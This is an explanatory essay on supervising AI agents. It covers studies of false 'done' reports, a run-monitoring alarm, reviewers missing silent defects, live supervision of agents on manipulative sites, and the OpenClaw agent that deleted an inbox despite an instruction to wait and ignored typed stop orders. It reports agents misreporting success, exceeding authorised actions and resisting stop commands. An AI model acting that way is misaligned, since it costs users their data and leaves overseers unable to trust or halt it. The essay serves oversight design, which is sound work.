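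Better agents are not necessarily more candid. A much weaker agent, given the same tasks, admitted failure 142 times. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies tasks in simulated personal apps and finds that false claims of success account for 75.8% of failures among agents that say when they have finished. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now measures false completion claims and acknowledges that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without checking them.

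Some of these claims are true only of a smaller job than the one the user assigned. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the work never arrived, though anyone who knew about the mistake could have fixed it in a minute.

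A false report also uses up the time available to undo a mistake, because it gives the user no reason to look further. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents by disrupting the websites they were using. One agent submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged success response, and stopped without checking the status of the order. A real customer might have discovered the failure only when no refund came, perhaps after the deadline for returns. Someone watching live would probably have missed it too, since they would have had the same reason as the agent to think the return had gone through. Opening the order page afterwards would have revealed that it had not.

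### An alarm instead of a watcher

Kumar and colleagues also built an alarm that monitors a run live without a person. After every step, their program computes a risk score S from six signals. These include how much text the model generates, whether it writes phrases such as "not working", how unusual the timing and the changes on the screen are compared with successful runs, and whether the agent keeps returning to the same screens. One odd step proves little, so the program adds the scores up:

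W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + S(t) − 0.5)

Suspicious steps raise W and ordinary ones lower it, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 in the main setting. If every step scored 1.5, W would rise by one point per step and the alarm would sound at step 17. The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of them.

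The alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and went off in 6.6% of the successful runs. A person who checked only the runs where it went off would have looked at about 49 of the 361 runs (one in seven) and found a real failure in 30 of them (three in five). A more sensitive setting caught 60.6% of the failures, but it went off in 15.9% of the successful runs and typically caught failures only 19 steps before the end.

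The alarm caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in document or media-player tasks. Many of the failures it missed were short runs in which the agent did nothing unusual before claiming success, so W had no time to build up. In one document task, the agent perfectly carried out a plan that contained wrong assumptions about formatting. Operator's misaddressed email and misdated reminder look like mistakes of this type, so an alarm based on the agent's behaviour would probably have missed them too.

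Much of the signal comes from the length of the run. An alarm that only counted steps caught 34% of the failures at a similar rate of false alarms. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* had independently come to treat an unusually long run as a sign of trouble.

Stopping the agent at every alarm would be a mistake, because some of the interrupted runs would have succeeded. Doing this in a replay of the recorded runs, with the alarm set to be slightly more sensitive, cut the share of completed tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. The researchers had better results when the alarm triggered a stronger AI model to correct the agent. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks this way, the alarm sounded in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Some of these may have succeeded by luck, since a second attempt can go differently.

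The best model for explaining failures may be the wrong one to intervene while an agent is still working. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI models on simulated office work such as refunds and product recalls. It restored the exact state before a chosen step, replaced one action, and measured how much more often the agent then succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing a run it had seen in full and knew had failed, but it was the weakest of five at intervening during a run without knowing how the run would end.

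### People who check the trace

Human reviewers are more reliable than the agent's own report, but they still miss a large share of errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once, including one to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers to that task were wrong. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants in those runs noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

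The researchers then tried three ways to summarize a trace. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. The flowchart made that approach easy to see, but the error was in how the agent carried out a single step.

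For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
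|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time, but it did not help participants find more errors, and the small gain in accuracy could easily be chance. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the difference in accuracy consists of two correct answers they rejected when using the ordinary trace. They therefore found about 54% of the errors (d) with each display, even though they knew that their job was to check.

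Several things probably limited how much the checklist helped. Many participants redid the task themselves on the web, which would have reduced the difference between the two displays. Others checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. The check marks were also based on the agent's own account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green check mark beside that requirement. This could explain why people became more confident in wrong answers.

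Other designs may make review faster. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about three steps in twelve mattered for verifying the answer. Its tool reopens the relevant pages as the agent left them, with the same filters and search terms, so a user can see, for example, that the agent searched in the wrong city. In a test with 14 people, successful checks took less time with the tool. That result is only about speed, and the tool misses about one relevant page in seven.

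### Mistakes that pass the tests

Programmers have an advantage over most reviewers because they can run the agent's work and see whether it fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when defective code passes its tests. Thirty-six people each completed six small programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had an obvious defect, which made the supplied tests fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

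Participants readily noticed the obvious defects, but they fixed the silent ones in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The fix rate ranged from 8% to 75% by task, so the average is a poor guide to any particular error. Among those who missed a silent defect and rated their confidence, 79% chose 4 or 5 out of 5.

Almost everyone did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but it was hard to choose a check that could expose the defect. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 of the 71 tasks, but misread it in five of those.

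Finding the defect also took time. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also went longer without typing in the successful tasks, possibly because they were reading or thinking. In the second half, after seeing their earlier results, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first half. They checked no more often than before, but more of their checks exposed the defect.

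AI reviewers have similar trouble. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight models on software with planted changes that left all the existing tests passing. None of the models came close to identifying all the changes.

At these detection rates, reversible mistakes become expensive. In the earlier example, the agent makes a $200 error in one task out of twenty, which someone could fully undo if they knew about it. The expected loss after review is $4.60 per task with d at 0.54 and $6.10 with d at 0.39, compared with $1.00 when review finds nine errors in ten. But the watcher assumed earlier, who prevents 30% of errors, would save only $1.38 or $1.83 per task for $5 worth of attention. Even the 30% figure is generous, because it assumes that people notice 60% of errors live, when reviewers with minutes to spare find about half.

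### What it costs to start again

Even when review finds the mistake, the agent may have spent an hour building on it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began *When Should Users Check?* by observing eight people handle errors by real agents. Most followed the same cycle. They checked whether the final screen looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one, corrected the agent there, and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check only at the end.

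The researchers turned this cycle into a model that decides when the agent should pause. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. In a simplified version with the same values for every step, r is the probability that the agent gets a step right, c the time to confirm, g the time to inspect one step, e the time to explain the correction, and h the time the agent needs to redo one step. V(i) is the shortest expected time from step i to the end. If the first wrong step is m, the expected time is

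T(i, j) = c + r^(j − i) · V(j) + Σ r^(m − i − 1) · (1 − r) · [(m − i)g + e + (j − m + 1)h + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every m from i + 1 to j. The user always spends c. If all the steps are right, the agent carries on from j. Otherwise the user pays for the part in square brackets. For example, if the user checks after step 5 and the error is in step 3, they inspect three steps and the agent redoes three.

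The program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. For each step, it tries every position for the next check and keeps the one with the lowest expected time. Checks move closer together when the agent is unreliable or redoing a step is slow, and further apart when confirming takes a long time. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when r was 70% or less, and only the final check when r was 99%.

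Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, using a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks along the way cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

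These figures probably overstate the benefit for current agents. Every run in the time comparison contained an error, but at the reliability the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors. In those runs, an extra check only adds time. Agents have also improved. The one that Kumar and colleagues tested completed 80% of its tasks in an average of 19 actions, which corresponds to about 98.8% reliability per action if errors are independent. At that level, a short task would need few or no intermediate checks under the model. Checks matter more in a long task, because an early error can spoil much more work.

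### A check that pays when everything is reversible

Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes copying figures from invoices into a spreadsheet and then 40 minutes writing a report from them. It has a 10% chance of copying the wrong column. It sends nothing to anyone, and every file has an earlier version, so the user can undo each step completely. A check takes two minutes and always reveals the error, and the second attempt succeeds. The table leaves out errors in the report itself, which the user would find at the end in any case.

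| Plan | User's time | Average time redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only at the end | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Check the spreadsheet as well | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Watch the whole run | 60 minutes | 0 minutes at best | 60 minutes |

The two-minute check halfway through saves 40 minutes in one run out of ten, or four minutes per run on average. It would still break even if the chance of an error were 5%. It may also be a better check than the one at the end, because the wrong column is easier to spot beside the invoices than in the totals of a finished report.

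The calculation treats a minute of waiting as equal to a minute of checking, as Zhou and colleagues do. But a user who is asleep or busy with other work while the agent runs may hardly mind if it has to start again. In this example, the extra check is worthwhile only if a minute of waiting is at least half as bad for the user as a minute of checking.

Lost time is therefore a good reason to pause the agent at a useful point, even when the user can undo every step, but it is hardly a reason to watch the agent work. If lost time is the only damage, watching a run of H minutes takes H minutes of attention and prevents at most pH minutes of repeated work on average, where p is the chance of an error. Watching also saves a little time searching for the error afterwards, but rarely enough to make up the difference.

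Watching briefly near the start is easier to justify, because early errors waste the most work. Watching live can also reveal choices that the agent never reports. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, an assumption that affected the ticket price. Two of the twelve participants noticed, one because the agent brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. If the agent paused to list its assumptions, every user would have the same chance to correct them.

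## Forty-eight people supervising a browser agent live

People who check an agent's finished work find about half of its errors, even with several minutes for each answer. Someone watching live has only seconds for each step, but may be able to prevent the error. In the formula for expected loss, the watcher's value depends on n, the chance of noticing an error, and k, the chance of then stopping it in time. The earlier calculations assumed 60% for n and 50% for k.

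Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise an agent on live websites. The tasks contained planted problems: a step that would leak private information, instructions to the agent hidden in a page, or a manipulative page design. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table and the form has an optional box for the user's date of birth. Filling it in reveals information the restaurant doesn't need, but on the screen it looks like filling in any other box.

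The researchers compared four ways of supervising:

- **Prompts at risky steps.** The agent worked by itself and asked the person only when it reached a step that seemed risky.
- **Approval of every action.** The agent waited for permission before each step.
- **A shared plan with live execution.** The person and the agent settled the plan first, and the person then followed the agent as it carried the plan out.
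- **A hybrid.** This combined elements of the other arrangements.

Supervision can reduce harm by making problematic actions less likely to arise or by helping the person stop them when they do. Chen and colleagues examined these effects separately. The supervision strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people faced a problematic action than on whether they stopped it. Problematic actions arose less often under the strategies that used a plan, but having a plan did not help people as much in stopping an action once it was visible.

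The two results need to be kept apart because a plan can reduce harm without making anyone better at supervising. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 tasks produce a problematic action without a plan and 20 do with one, and that people stop half of these actions either way. Then 20 harmful actions get through without a plan and 10 with one. In terms of the formula, the plan has halved the harm by lowering p, the chance of an error, while n and k stay the same.

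A lower p also makes watching less worthwhile. In the earlier example of a message someone has already read, watching saved $3.00 per task. If a plan halved the chance of an error, watching would save $1.50 for the same ten minutes of attention.

A plan probably helps because it lets the person remove a bad step before the agent reaches it. Someone who reads "create an account on the restaurant's site" can cross it out and ask for a booking as a guest. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* similarly revised plans with their agents and suggested solutions in advance, sometimes explicitly to prevent mistakes they already knew about. But a plan can only cover what someone foresees, which excludes an instruction hidden in a page that neither the person nor the agent has opened yet.

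### Risky steps that look routine

Participants' comments help explain why stopping a problematic action was hard. According to Chen and colleagues, even people who had the controls they needed had to recognise, while the agent was working, that a particular step called for their judgement. A person could watch the agent type a date of birth into the booking form and take it for ordinary form-filling.

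This is a problem for any strategy that relies on showing people more. A person who must approve every action will be shown the harmful step, but among many harmless steps that come with the same question. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximising human involvement does not by itself make supervision effective. Their participants did not consistently prefer one strategy, and the clearest differences between situations were in how much they trusted the agent.

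Knowing the subject may help people recognise a risky step more than experience with agents does. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers reviewed an agent's code. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The exact percentages are unreliable because only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. But the pattern makes sense, because a user needs to know what restaurants normally ask for to object to the date of birth.

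### People watching Operator on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, examined one kind of planted problem in more detail: "dark patterns", or page designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. They built 16 websites in the style of well-known shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern. One site used confusing wording to get people to agree to personalised advertising when they only wanted to subscribe to a video creator.

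Twenty-two people each did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The setup imitated Operator's watch mode, but participants saw a recording instead of a live agent. They could pause the recording, let it keep playing to show approval, or skip the rest to show disagreement. The researchers had not told them that the study was about manipulation.

Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their detailed results show a benefit in only ten. In those ten, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising the agent. They avoided it less often in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided it with or without the agent. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so one person can shift it by about nine points.

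A bigger problem with using this result as evidence for watching is that it compares people supervising Operator with people working alone, so part of the improvement may be due to Operator. The researchers had already tested Operator without a supervisor on the same 16 sites. It avoided the manipulation on 11 and stopped to ask the user on the other five. The table shows these two groups of sites separately.

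| Manipulative design | Avoided by people doing the task | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Operator stopped to ask: | | |
| Settings that assume consent | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of these five | 32.8% | 54.0% |
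| Average of the 11 that Operator avoided | 89.9% | 98.4% |

If the recordings showed Operator behaving as it had in the first test, the supervisors of the 11 easier tasks only had to let a successful agent continue, so their near-perfect score is little evidence of whether they would have caught a mistake. In the five harder tasks, Operator handed the decision to the person, who avoided the manipulation only about half the time. These five had the lowest success rates of all 16, even though they were the ones in which Operator had recognised that a person should decide.

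In a situation similar to the registration task, Chen and colleagues found that participants working alone often accepted a demand to create an account as normal, because so many websites require one. A supervisor with the same habit would see nothing wrong when an agent registered on their behalf.

People also avoided manipulation by ending tasks early. Tang and colleagues found that supervisors often gave up on a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them from tricks they had not noticed. Participants in the experiment could skip the rest of a recording without consequence, but a real user would have to finish the task themselves or start the agent again. Stopping every odd-looking run would also end some that were going to succeed, as Kumar and colleagues found with their alarm.

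### What supervisors missed

Supervising also changed what people looked at. One panel of the display showed Operator's plan in text, and the other showed its actions on the page. Most participants moved their attention between the two, though some relied only on the text. Eight described switching back and forth and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly.

Even with the text, 13 of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One saw it pick a product and assumed the product was the cheapest. People who are trying to understand the agent have less attention left for the page, where the manipulation is.

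Participants also tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the trash bags that Operator had chosen, but later went back to the website and decided they might be too small. This person had been watching at the right time and could have paused the recording, but had no reason to compare the bags with others until they looked at the page themselves.

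In a questionnaire after each task, participants said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues see this as a sign that supervision narrows attention. However, the gap is small, and some of it could arise because people see less of a trick when the agent they are watching steers around it.

Several participants suggested a better arrangement, in which the agent would fill in forms and search for information, but they would choose between products and make financial decisions. One asked to see the three best options before the agent went any further. For the trash bags, pausing to compare sizes would have taken the person less time than following the whole purchase, and would have drawn attention to the choice that mattered.

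### When people step in

The people in these experiments faced problems that researchers had planted. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded how people supervise an agent without planted problems. Twenty people each used an agent in their own browser to complete ten web tasks chosen by the researchers and ten they chose themselves. The agent highlighted each action on the page before carrying it out, and users could let it continue, pause it or take over at any time.

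The resulting collection of 400 sessions is called CowCorpus. The researchers measured how often and how late in the task each person stepped in, how much they did, and whether they gave control back. A computer program then sorted the participants into four groups.

| Pattern | How often they step in | When | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | Leave the agent to finish |
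| Takeover | Seldom | Usually late | Tend to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes return control |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently return control |

The researchers set the number of groups at four, and there were only 20 people, so at least one group had five members or fewer. The table is therefore more useful for describing different habits than for estimating how common each one is.

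These intervention habits would matter most when damage builds up gradually, as when an agent enters the wrong discount in 400 customer records. A collaborative user who steps in a quarter of the way through would spare 300 records, while a takeover user who waits until the work is four-fifths done would spare 80.

CowCorpus records only participants' actions, so it cannot show how many errors they noticed. A hands-off user might have watched closely and found nothing to correct, noticed a mistake and tolerated it, or stopped paying attention. The record would be the same in each case, even though these possibilities imply very different values of n.

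Some participants stepped in to correct a wrong click or free an agent that was repeating itself. Some took over because the agent could not handle a menu or a CAPTCHA. Others saw what the agent was choosing and supplied preferences they had not thought to mention, such as a brand of toothpaste. Users of Claude Code likewise interrupt most often to add missing context or corrections. Such interventions can save time or improve the result, but many have little to do with preventing harm.

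A few of the reasons better support the argument for selective watching. Participants sometimes stopped the agent to prevent a mistake, especially one they could not undo. They did so particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors, so they knew where to look. That knowledge helps someone who gives an agent the same job every week, but not when the job is new.

Most of the tasks gave the agent little chance to do irreversible harm. Of the tasks participants chose themselves, about 58% were searches for information, and fewer than 5% involved shopping for products or booking services. Participants could also try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the collection probably leaves out some of the worst runs.

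Guo and colleagues used the recordings to train AI models to predict when a user would step in, so that an agent could ask only at those moments. In a test on 251 steps, 37 of which involved an intervention, their best model correctly predicted eight interventions and raised eight false alarms. Its accuracy was 85.3%, the same as always predicting that no one would step in.

Users still liked an agent that asked only when such a model predicted they would step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% more favourably, on average, than the original participants had rated the ordinary version. Asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, they gave it 5.25 out of 7, against a neutral 4.05 for the version that people had to monitor throughout. The ratings show that people welcomed not having to watch. The agent may still not have asked at the moments when a mistake would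 have done the most harm, because the model had learned from all kinds of interventions, including over the choice of toothpaste.

### The chance of noticing and the chance of stopping

The results from Tang and colleagues give a rough value for n. In the five tasks that Operator did not handle by itself, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average (range 25% to 82%), so the 60% assumed earlier is plausible but slightly high.

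The 54% estimate may be too high for someone who is simply watching, because it counts people who ended the task without recognising the trick, and because Operator's question may have alerted people to a decision they would otherwise have missed. But a watcher who knows the right name might do better than 54% at spotting a wrong one in an email's recipient field, because nobody has disguised it, whereas designers of manipulative pages try to keep people from noticing.

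There is less evidence about k. Tang and colleagues' participants could pause a recording, so they never had to react before a real action took effect. In CowCorpus, the agent took 12 or 13 seconds per action, and the user could see the next action highlighted on the page. That is often long enough to read an address and press pause. An agent that works faster, or carries out several actions between screenshots, leaves the user less time.

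The next table applies these values to the earlier example of a message that someone has already read. In that example, the expected loss without a watcher is $10 per task, and watching costs $5.

| Chance of noticing (n) | Saved if half of noticed errors stop in time (k = 0.5) | Saved if all noticed errors stop in time (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, as with the registration task | $1.25 | $2.50 |
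| 54%, the average of the five tasks | $2.70 | $5.40 |
| 82%, as with the confusing question | $4.10 | $8.20 |

Watching costs more than it saves in all three rows when k is 0.5, but saves more than it costs in two of them when k is 1, though only by 40 cents at the average rate of noticing. Raising k from 0.5 to 1, which guarantees a chance to stop, helps as much as doubling the share of errors that people notice. It is also much easier, since the agent only has to pause before the action.

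Live supervision may also work less well in everyday use than in the experiments. Participants knew that supervising was their job, whereas the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* did little real-time monitoring of their own agents. Tang and colleagues also put a manipulative design in every task. An ordinary user might watch many successful tasks before seeing an error, and has less reason to stay alert.

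The alertness that follows an obvious failure may wear off after even one uneventful task. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers who had just seen such a failure caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from six people, who were reviewing code instead of watching a screen.

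People also become less vigilant and lose track of what a system is doing when they supervise it for long periods, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* explains from earlier research on automation. CowCorpus sessions averaged about 100 seconds, and Tang and colleagues fitted 16 tasks, with questionnaires and interviews, into about an hour. GPT-6 Astra's simulated office tasks took roughly 40 minutes each, so someone watching one from start to finish would have to stay attentive about 24 times as long as the average CowCorpus user.

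## The deleted inbox: watching without a working stop

The supervisors in those experiments often failed to notice a problem. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, noticed one as it happened but could not stop it from her phone. On February 23, 2026, she posted on X that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to confirm before acting, and had then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. The post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). Because Yue noticed the error, n was 1 in the formula for expected loss, and the value of watching depended on k, the chance of stopping an error in time after noticing it.

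### What Yue saw and typed

OpenClaw ran on Yue's Mac mini, and she gave it instructions through a chat app on her phone. It handled her email by typing commands to a mail program instead of clicking on a screen. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old messages in other accounts when she asked it to check a personal inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

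The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced Yue's posts on his blog, describes the screenshot she published. The agent's commands appeared in the chat as it ran them, which gave Yue an unusually clear live view in text. One command carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep.

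At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent to describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. In the sequence given by Futurism's *Safety Last*, the agent issued more commands after the first two orders to stop. One of those commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes there.

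Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Ahmed's column mentions "a few lost emails" but also quotes a researcher who told a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent only "attempted to delete" emails. The command quoted above spared recent messages and those on the list, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration.

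Nearly all of this account comes from Yue. As CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out, nobody has published the session logs, and OpenClaw's developers have published no investigation. PC Gamer raised the possibility that the story was invented. But OpenClaw's code is public, so anyone can check which messages would have stopped the agent.

### How the agent could forget an instruction

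Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", during which the agent lost her original instruction. In *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, VelvetShark, a maintainer of OpenClaw's code, explains how this can happen.

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In VelvetShark's example, the window holds 200,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user's messages, the agent's standing instructions and every email it reads share that space. When the window is nearly full, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary and keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens word for word. It reloads the standing instructions from files, so they survive. An older instruction typed in the chat survives only if the summary includes it or the agent has already saved it to a file.

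If each email takes 500 tokens, a test inbox of 50 emails would fill an eighth of the window and never trigger compaction. In a large inbox, the window would fill after nearly 400 emails, and the agent would keep only about the last 40 word for word. OpenClaw would summarize the earlier text, including any instruction given before the first email.

This would explain why Yue's tests did not warn her. The same instruction had worked for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, and she later said trusting that result was a "rookie mistake." Longer testing would not have helped unless the test inbox was large enough to fill the window.

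As a safeguard, OpenClaw prompts the model shortly before compaction to save anything important to a file. This works only if the model identifies the instruction as important. A single large batch of email can also overfill the context window before the safeguard runs, and OpenClaw then compresses the conversation without saving anything first.

VelvetShark accepts Yue's explanation, and the mechanism is real, but that does not prove it was the cause in her case. Yue herself wondered whether she had missed an instruction to "be proactive" in the agent's files, though she had deleted every one she could find before the incident.

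The agent's own account is little help in determining whether compaction had erased the instruction to wait. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when she asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied that it did and had violated it. But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given that answer even if the original was gone.

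Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but probably not why it continued after Yue told it to stop. Yue's orders were new messages, which OpenClaw would normally have kept word for word.

### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" did not work

If a user's whole message was "/stop" or one of six words ("stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt"), OpenClaw's program ended the run itself, whatever the model was doing. It sent any other message to the model as ordinary conversation. The six words appear in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the code change that later extended the list. The check ignored capitalization but not extra words, so "STOP OPENCLAW" went to the model instead of ending the run.

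OpenClaw (2026) released a longer list within days of Yue's post, in version 2026.2.24. It covers all three of her orders.

| Message | Ended the run before the change | Ends the run since the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |
| "Stop" | Yes | Yes |

So her phone probably did offer a way to stop the agent. According to PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware, several users told her afterwards that "stop" by itself would have worked. But a person in a hurry types what they would shout at another person, and few would guess that adding the agent's name keeps the stop command from working.

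Matching the whole message prevents an instruction like "Stop archiving the newsletters" from ending the task when it should only change it. But if the program ends a harmless run by mistake, the user only has to restart it, whereas if it misses a real order to stop, the user may lose hundreds of emails. It is therefore safer to stop when a message is ambiguous.

A stop button avoids the ambiguity. OpenClaw had one, but it was in the web control panel, and Yue was watching in a chat app.

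Even the longer list works only if the user types the right words. OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes "halt" but no longer "wait", which the code accepted in February. In June, the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) listed a fix for another fault, which made "/stop" do nothing while OpenClaw was compacting a conversation at the user's request.

By default, OpenClaw now holds an ordinary message until the next "model boundary", when the program calls the model again. If the agent has just started a command that works through the whole inbox, a new instruction has no effect until that command finishes. According to the help page, users should ask the agent to end commands running in the background, so they have to rely on the same agent that is causing the problem. Yue's screenshot mentions a loop, but without the logs nobody can say whether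 it was a single command or whether "stop" would have ended it.

If the agent was moving two messages a second to the trash, stopping it with "Do not do that" at 6:01 would have saved the 240 messages it trashed before "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, and more that it trashed while Yue ran to the computer. Some damage happens too fast for any stop command to prevent, as when an agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds.

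Live watching is useful only if the stop command works on the device where the person is watching. The program must carry out the stop without leaving the decision to the model, ending the command already running and preventing the next one. It also helps to stop the agent before asking it questions. Yue's first message was a question, and the agent could go on deleting while she waited for an answer. OpenClaw's current settings include an "interrupt" mode in which any new message ends the current run and starts a fresh one. In that mode, her question at 6:00 should have interrupted the deletion.

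### Telling the agent to ask, or making it ask

Yue had asked for confirmation only through an instruction to the model. The model had to retain the instruction, apply it to deleting emails, and then wait, and nothing outside the model checked that it did.

Saving the instruction in a file solves the first of these problems. After the incident, the agent wrote itself a permanent rule to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. That rule would survive compaction, but the model could still fail to follow it. VelvetShark, who recommends such files, warns that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and that real safety requires permission gates and restrictions on tools.

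Agents also overstep limits when they have no long inbox to read. SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 test by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, who gave agents 286 tasks, each with an authorised and an unauthorised way to proceed. For example, an agent allowed to read a developer forum might instead post there under the user's name. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 10.5% for the best combination of model and software and 26.6% for the worst, and agents that completed more tasks were no better at staying within their limits. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because the researchers built the tasks around situations where agents are likely to overstep. Even a much lower rate would be too high if a rule were the only thing protecting an inbox.

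Software can enforce confirmation without relying on the model. If the agent tried to delete 300 messages, the mail program could hold the request, send Yue the number and a list, and delete nothing until she pressed a button. The program would have waited even if the agent had forgotten her instruction. In the formula, this raises a, the probability that a prompt appears, to 1 for every deletion that goes through the program. Yue would almost certainly have refused, since she expected only suggestions. The choice of which actions trigger a prompt still matters because of approval fatigue.

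OpenClaw already had a gate of this kind for typed commands. Version 2026.2.15, which OpenClaw (2026) released before the incident, improved the approval buttons in the chat service Discord. Yue has not said how she set up approvals, but they evidently did not stop these commands.

One possible reason is that a gate can be too coarse. If it approves programs by name, a user who allows the mail program so that the agent can search without asking may also have allowed it to delete. A gate inside the mail program could distinguish searching from deleting. Gates can also have bugs. Version 2026.2.24 fixed cases in which the text shown for approval could differ from the command that would run. But developers can test a gate for such faults and fix them, which is much harder to do with a model's failures to follow instructions.

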